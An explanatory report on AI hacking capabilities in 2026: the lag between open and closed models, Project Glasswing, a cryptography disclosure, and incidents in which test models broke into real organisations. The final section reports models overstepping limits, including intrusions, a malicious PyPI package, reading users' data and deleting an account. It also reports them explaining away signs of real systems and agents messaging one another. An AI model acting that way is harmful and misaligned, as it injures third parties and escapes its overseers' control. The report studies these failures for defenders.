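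K3 was much closer to the leading models in other subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a model trained on those answers would have had few good examples of hacking in its training data. This explanation fits the scores but is unproven, and the weakness did not last long.

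Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), show that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of building attacks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

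Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to do more safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on a risk framework, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay set a useful precedent, but it was short. Z.ai had also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and their maintainers are unlikely to have fixed them all in two weeks.

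In October, Lee and Barry, of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index that combines hacking tests. They estimated that it was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and published the weights in early November. It had curbed the model's hacking ability by removing related material from the training data and practice environments. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 had solved 33.3% three months earlier, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement the model would otherwise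 have made. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could download that instead.

AISI concluded in December that downloadable models were still about as far behind the best closed ones as before, because K3.1 Pro did as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models in June. This also settled the question left open in July, since anyone could now download a model that matched Mythos Preview's jump in ability, about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared.

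### What a simulated network shows about a bank or hospital

The December ranges resemble a real institution more closely than The Last Ones did. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes all three:

- Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2.
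- In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no passwords and can reach only a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind it have up-to-date patches. K3.1 Pro finished once in 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.
- Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker, and a security review found none. Neither model completed it in 12 attempts.

K3.1 Pro refused none of these tasks, and AISI didn't need to alter or trick it. The results show that a freely downloadable model can carry out a long attack on a small network without human help, and that antivirus software and other basic precautions don't reliably stop it.

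An attacker can also try again, which makes a one-in-ten success rate more worrying. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success. A successful run cost around $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker would pay roughly $420 per success on the harder of the two Doing Life networks.

That calculation assumes nobody notices the failures. These ranges also had no defenders, and there was still no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose each of the 23 steps had a one-in-ten chance of alerting staff, who then shut the intruder out. Only 9% of attacks would get through every step unnoticed, and K3.1 Pro's success rate on Doing Life would fall from 30% to less than 3%. Real alarms are less regular, and an attacker could tell the model to avoid setting them off. Even so, the test is a poor guide to how an attack would go at a large bank whose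 security staff are on duty day and night. The test conditions are much closer to those at a small hospital with nobody watching its network at the weekend.

In other ways a real institution may be easier to attack than the range. Many hospitals run unsupported software, whereas AISI had patched the machines in Doing Life Advanced. A large bank also has far more machines than the range, and any of them may have a flaw. It probably uses cloud services too, which the ranges lacked.

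Reaching the end of a range also does not show what harm a model could cause, such as how long a bank's payments would stop, whether a hospital could restore its records from a backup, or whether the model could operate a pump or a turbine. AISI did not test exploit-building in December, so K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on these networks and still be worse at creating new exploits. With only 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI could also have missed modest differences between the two models.

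Most encouragingly, both models failed on the Zero Energy range. This suggests that an institution with no known weaknesses could keep out the best open-weight attackers of late 2026, though few banks or hospitals are in that position. This protection may not last long, because OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models solved the same range in every run they completed, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

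### Why the estimates differ

The estimates vary partly because they measure different skills and count from different dates:

| Open-weight model | Source | Skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
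| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Lee and Barry | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Faisal, on AISI's results | Attacks on three simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

A model can be ahead at one part of hacking and months behind at another, as GLM-5.3 was. General ability is also an unreliable guide to hacking ability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average across all subjects, a smaller gap than Lee and Barry's figure for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind overall, where it matched a closed model from December 2025, than at hacking, where it matched one from February 2026. These differences probably depend a lot on what each developer chooses to train for.

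Estimates also differ in when they start and stop counting. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The first figure matters for preparation because it measures how long the capability was available only in closed models. The second also includes the 29 days after publication. For hacking, the estimate of four and a half months runs to the day Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. It would be almost two weeks longer if it ran to the day Moonshot published the weights and gave up control of the model.

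Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the lag longer. The lag would also be longer for attackers who use only their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Criminals who can afford to rent larger machines can run larger open-weight models without waiting for the small ones to catch up.

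Developers tend to overrate their own models when comparing them with others. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 when CAISI gave it a programming test it could not have seen in training.

The fall from "six to seven months" in October to "four and a half" in December is not good evidence that the lag is shrinking, because the estimates cover different models, tests and dates. AISI's own series is a better guide to the trend, and it suggests that the lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026 and has changed little since.

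### From lag to preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, because those with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same capability. Defenders who have to wait for access lose some of that time.

Start counting on the day a closed model first reaches a certain level of hacking skill. An open-weight model reaches the same level after a lag of L weeks. Defenders get access to the capability after d weeks, so their preparation time is L − d. They then need R weeks to find a flaw, fix it and install the repair, which means they finish in week d + R. If this is later than week L, attackers can use the open-weight model against the unrepaired system in the meantime:

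exposure = max(0, d + R − L)

The "max" sets the exposure to zero when defenders finish early.

This example uses a lag of 20 weeks, close to the estimate for K3.1 Pro. The other figures are assumptions. A bank's website and a hospital scanner each contain a flaw that the new model can find, and the bank and the scanner's maker both get access to the model after two weeks.

The bank controls its own website. It needs one week to find the flaw, one to fix it and one to test and install the repair, so R is 3. It finishes in week 5, 15 weeks before the open-weight model arrives, so its exposure is zero.

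The scanner's maker finds the flaw in two weeks, then needs 26 weeks to write a repair and check that the scanner is still safe for patients. Its engineers need another 24 weeks to visit all the hospitals. R is therefore 52, and the exposure is 2 + 52 − 20 = 34 weeks. With a lag of seven months instead of 20 weeks, the exposure would be about 24 weeks. Even a lag of ten months, at the top of AISI's range for 2025, would leave the scanner exposed for about 11 weeks.

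The scanner's exposure falls by a week for each week cut from the wait for access or from the repair work, and for each week added to the lag. But the repair work can be shortened far more than the wait. Immediate access would reduce the exposure by two weeks at most, and a two-week delay like Z.ai's would also reduce it by two. If hospitals could install the repair over the network in two weeks, without waiting for an engineer, the exposure would fall from 34 weeks to 12.

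For the bank, access matters more. If it can't use the closed model and waits for the open-weight one, d equals L, and the website is exposed for the full three weeks of repair work. Early access is therefore most valuable to defenders who can act on it quickly.

### What the formula leaves out

Defenders face attackers who misuse or steal a closed model, and governments with a model of their own, before downloadable models catch up. Defenders with access to a closed model may also be slowed by safeguards that block their requests. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after safeguards on US models hindered the work.

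The formula also leaves out the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger with the Firefox browser, whose security fixes become public before users receive the update. They used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A model that could never have found a flaw may be able to exploit it after studying the fix. If the scanner's maker published its fix before the engineers began their visits, the last hospitals could be exposed for the full 24 weeks, however long downloadable models take to match closed ones at finding new flaws.

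The formula covers one flaw and one new model at a time, but a software maker may receive hundreds of reports together, and R grows for the ones it fixes last. Defenders may also miss a flaw that an attacker later finds with the same model. And if open-weight models improve substantially every few months, a manufacturer that needs a year for each repair will always be behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar worry from a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

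Nobody knows in advance how long freely downloadable models will take to match the best closed ones at hacking. An institution planning its repairs should use the short end of the range, about four months, because preparing too early usually does less harm than being caught unprepared.

Finally, the formula counts weeks of exposure, not the harm done in them. A scanner that a hospital has disconnected from its network may be exposed for a year without any attacker reaching it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, similarly notes that the Firefox exploits work only if the attacker can get people to visit a particular website. Earlier that October, Lambert had argued that releasing GLM-5.3's weights had done little visible harm, though he became less confident after a run of serious flaws later in the month. An exploit is only one part of an attack, and an institution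 can still stop the attack at another stage while it waits for the repair.

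## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The partners had a head start of about seven months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking skill. The benefit depended on how many repairs people could finish in that time.

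### The April announcement

News of Claude Mythos got out early when a draft blog post leaked through human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will also have built one that is good at hacking, even if it didn't intend to. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

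Anthropic described three examples involving flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without helping attackers now.

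Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Nine were technology or security companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Free use of a model helps most with finding flaws, which turned out to be easier than the rest of the work.

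Anthropic predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The first downloadable model of this class arrived five months later.

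### From discovery to repair

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered Claude Mythos's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

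Repairs to open-source software went more slowly. Anthropic had used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May, the flaws that the model rated high or critical had got this far:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
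| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | About 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The numbers don't follow exactly from one another because Anthropic's count of 530 includes 175 unchecked reports. Some maintainers had asked for reports that nobody had checked.

The main bottlenecks are checking the flaws and fixing them. Researchers had checked only 28% of the reported flaws, because someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, see whether a fix already exists and write a report. Maintainers had then fixed only 14% of the flaws that Anthropic told them about. Several said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that hadn't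 been fixed yet.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of repairs. Most reports were less than 90 days old, which is how long a finder usually waits before making a flaw public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

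The backlog remained nearly five months after the launch, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the list and maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, could not reconcile the two figures. Even 421 is only about a quarter of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The 90 days had run out or nearly run out for all of those, so the age of the reports no longer explained much of the backlog.

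Waiting also carries a risk, because attackers can find the same flaws independently, just as other defenders have. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws on the list before Anthropic reported them.

Companies that own their code patched flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic didn't say how serious those flaws were. It attributed the speed to customers fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually require volunteers and careful coordination. Having people who can change the code seems to matter more than having the best model.

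A patch helps a hospital or water company only once they install it, and Anthropic published no figures on installation. Finding vulnerabilities faster also means more patches to test and install. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many as usual. Institutions with small IT teams therefore have more patching to do just as delaying it becomes more dangerous.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the model's ability

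Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive and was at first almost the only source of information about it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

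Outside tests support the claim about exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated networks AISI was then using, and it did far better than the open-weight GLM-5.2 on CAISI's browser test. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in hacking skill that spring, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was small.

Schneier's argument is stronger for finding flaws, which is a separate skill. Mozilla's figures are suggestive, but they compare two versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. By August, according to Z.ai's own results, its open-weight GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

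Anthropic's severity ratings were too high. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Of the five reports received by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its checked findings are real, because the list contains more withdrawn flaws (245) than repaired ones (202). But maintainers have not yet dealt with most flaws on the list, and the withdrawn ones make up 9% of the total, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's claim. That share could still rise as maintainers work through the rest.

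Anthropic therefore seems to have overstated how serious the flaws were, and perhaps how far ahead of its rivals Mythos was at finding them, but not how well it could exploit them. The model's exact rank makes little difference to a bank's planning because, as Banco de España pointed out, attackers' tools would be improving steadily even if Mythos were no better than its rivals.

### Who was left out

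The launch partners were nearly all large American technology companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and none were hospitals or utilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that its first group of about 50 had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well.

There is a good argument for giving big software companies access first. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, while a hospital that found the same flaw could only report it and wait. Each additional user of the model also makes it more likely that someone will misuse it or lose control of a password. Anthropic looked for partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, a criterion that a rural water company could never meet. It estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

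The argument is weaker for specialised software. Programs that manage patient records or control pumps often come from small suppliers, and Microsoft has no reason to check them. Institutions also make their own mistakes, such as leaving a remote login unprotected, and suppliers won't find these for them.

Even so, a small hospital would probably have gained little from direct access to Mythos Preview. It rarely has the source code of the software it uses, or anyone with time to sort through hundreds of reports. Giving its suppliers access would help more, as would money for staff to install the suppliers' updates.

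Many large banks outside the United States, by contrast, have skilled security teams that could have used the model at once. Banco de España argued that firms outside the US needed access to Glasswing or something like it. Finance is so interconnected that unrepaired flaws in one country could let attacks spread to others. The lack of access also affected supervisors. The largest European banks undergo mock attacks to test their defences, and Banco de España wanted the testers to be able to imitate criminals who use models such as Mythos, which is difficult for testers who have never had access to one.

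### Wider access and a government suspension

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the sectors it had neglected. Many supply software that other institutions rely on, and all of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the 200 partners it had.

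The same month, the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Anthropic's next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted. But the episode gave a bank in Madrid or a hospital in Leeds a good reason not to build its defences around one American company's model. An open-weight model running on the institution's own machines may be less capable, but no government or developer can switch it off.

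In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) names hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, the kinds of institution that had waited longest for access. Some of the signatories sell security products, but their estimate was about right, since a downloadable model comparable to Mythos appeared some ten weeks later.

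Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models with some of the safeguards removed. According to the Anthropic project page, the company expanded the program to three levels of access on 6 October and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Security teams can apply for the level that suits their work, so a small firm that protects several hospitals no longer has to wait for an invitation, though Anthropic can still turn it down.

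In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that the model reached a "critical" level of cyber security risk. Its plan was less restrictive than Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its whole model. OpenAI's approach lets everyone else use the model for other work sooner, but it depends on safeguards that reliably block dangerous requests. Anthropic had said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for models of this class.

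Under both programmes, a private company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The two companies faced a similar choice about early warning when their models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. Institutions use cryptography to keep data secret, and to sign messages and software updates so that the recipient can check who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. A quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could one day solve some of these problems, so governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different ones.

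In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI could hardly have acquired this skill at a better time, because the world was just choosing new cryptographic methods and could test them before relying on them.

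On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

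The government had published its own warning on 2 December. Three agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. One cryptographer said that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

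Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts.

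As with Glasswing, a few governments and large companies got information before everyone else. Other institutions are at less of a disadvantage this time, because the replacement methods are already public. A hospital can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. They know what the weaknesses are, so this is some evidence that the weaknesses are serious. The NCSC still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. US government agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Few hospitals could move as quickly as the AI companies, which have newer technology and more engineers than most institutions.

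### Acting on a warning that names no algorithm

Institutions first need to distinguish two announcements. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The joint statement says the weaknesses announced in December are unrelated to this research. NIST (2026) assessed the published results and remains confident in its standards. A hospital that confused the two announcements might delay adopting the post-quantum methods it needs.

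*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about which encryption method was affected, since officials had not named it. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main methods of web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack common elliptic curves. Schneier heard from a source that one of those curves was broken, though cryptographers may call a method broken long before anyone can attack it in practice. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the guidance.

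Naming the algorithm would show every hostile government and rival developer where to look, and AI makes the search easier. But the guesses already suggest a likely place to look, while institutions lack the information to decide what to replace first. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak about what they learn. It is easy to justify keeping the methods of attack secret, but keeping the name secret becomes harder to justify over time, especially if some institutions are spending their limited time on systems that are not affected.

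An institution can still do a lot without knowing which old method is weak, because it would move to the same new methods in any case. The NSA (2026) advises organisations to list where they use cryptography, assess the risks and start with the most urgent systems. Most hospitals and utilities will make this list largely by asking their suppliers.

Data that must stay secret for a long time is urgent because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Such data is at risk if:

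years until the move is complete + years the data must stay secret > years until an attacker can break the old method

Suppose a hospital needs four years to move off RSA and elliptic curves, and its patients' records must stay private for 30 years. Records it sends just before the move is complete will stay private long enough only if the old method remains unbroken for 34 years from the start. A shop that also takes four years to move, but whose customers' card details expire after three, needs the old method to last only seven. The hospital should therefore move its records system early, even if RSA and elliptic curves turn out to be safe for another decade.

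An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's digital signature might be able to install harmful software on a pump controller or a scanner. The NSA warns that the part of a device that checks signatures may be impossible to update after purchase. A utility that buys controllers in 2027 and keeps them for 20 years should require post-quantum signatures in the contract, because it may otherwise have to replace the equipment.

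It should also require enough spare memory and processing power for later changes. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness is best measured by the ability to switch encryption methods, rather than by confidence in any one of them. Being able to switch would help even if a later AI model found a flaw in the new standards.

The NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet. The NSA knows what the AI companies found, so its suggestion is mild evidence that large RSA keys are still reasonably safe.

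Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get it without their owners doing anything. Old scanners and pump controllers usually don't update themselves, so hospitals and utilities will have more to do themselves than most businesses.

Nobody outside a small group knows how long defenders have. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at future findings. This may slow American discoveries, but other countries also have AI developers, as the joint statement points out. If open-weight models catch up in cryptography as quickly as they have in hacking, someone could find the same weaknesses with a downloadable model during 2027, years before most hospitals finish replacing their old encryption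 methods.

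## Models under test that broke into outside companies

Early access gives defenders time only if a new model does no harm before they get it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had broken into at least nine real organisations in total. No person had chosen any of them as a target.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic gave the fullest account of its cases in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but not which machines were off limits. A configuration error had in fact left it connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests,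 the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

In the oldest case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to end the test, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator access. It then read one person's personal information and changed the settings to make the machine easier to enter. Anthropic found this case in August and told the victim.

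Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In four separate runs of the test, the model broke into the company, which ran a web application with several hundred users. In the worst run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account, stopping only when the company's system no longer responded. It also found user accounts with names typical of hacking exercises. These were fairly obvious traces of intrusion if, as Anthropic suspects, other AI runs had left them behind.

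Claude Mythos 5 broke into a security company. The model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language, expecting the fictional company in its test to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the security company's live database.

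In the remaining case, an unreleased research model's practice target shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then searched about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company whose web application showed login details on a page that should have been private. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found the last three cases. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the cases the next day and notified the victims on 27 July, though three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April. Banks and hospitals should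 publish a security contact address and make sure somebody reads it, so that they can be told about break-ins quickly.

### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had false information about where they were. It revised this view in September and now also blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they explained away signs that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

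The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote more often that it might be dealing with real systems, but it carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet.

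Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%. The share in which it scanned the system, tried to get past a login or tried to change data fell from 21% to 2%. Such a notice costs almost nothing, so institutions might as well display one, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had told the model to ignore it.

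Newer models do better but still often take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did worse partly because its training left out some exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. Anthropic made that choice partly because its employees found the resulting version more usable, and it now calls the choice a mistake.

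Anthropic is judging its own products, and its view changed considerably within six weeks. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no other cases as serious as these four.

Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

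### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is the only one of the nine victims known to have caught the intruder itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face is a shared supplier, so an altered model could have reached other institutions and anyone else who downloaded it.

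The intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days. The AI system that the company uses to separate serious security alerts from routine ones flagged the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. It has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

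After its trouble with the safeguards on commercial models, Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and vet an open-weight model before they need one. The company also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems by running a model on its own machines.

OpenAI was slower, although the attacker was its own model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of its teams had seen a test agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Agents that were supposed to work separately were also leaving messages for one another. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this behaviour was, and the tests resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 11 July.

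Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out what happened next. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

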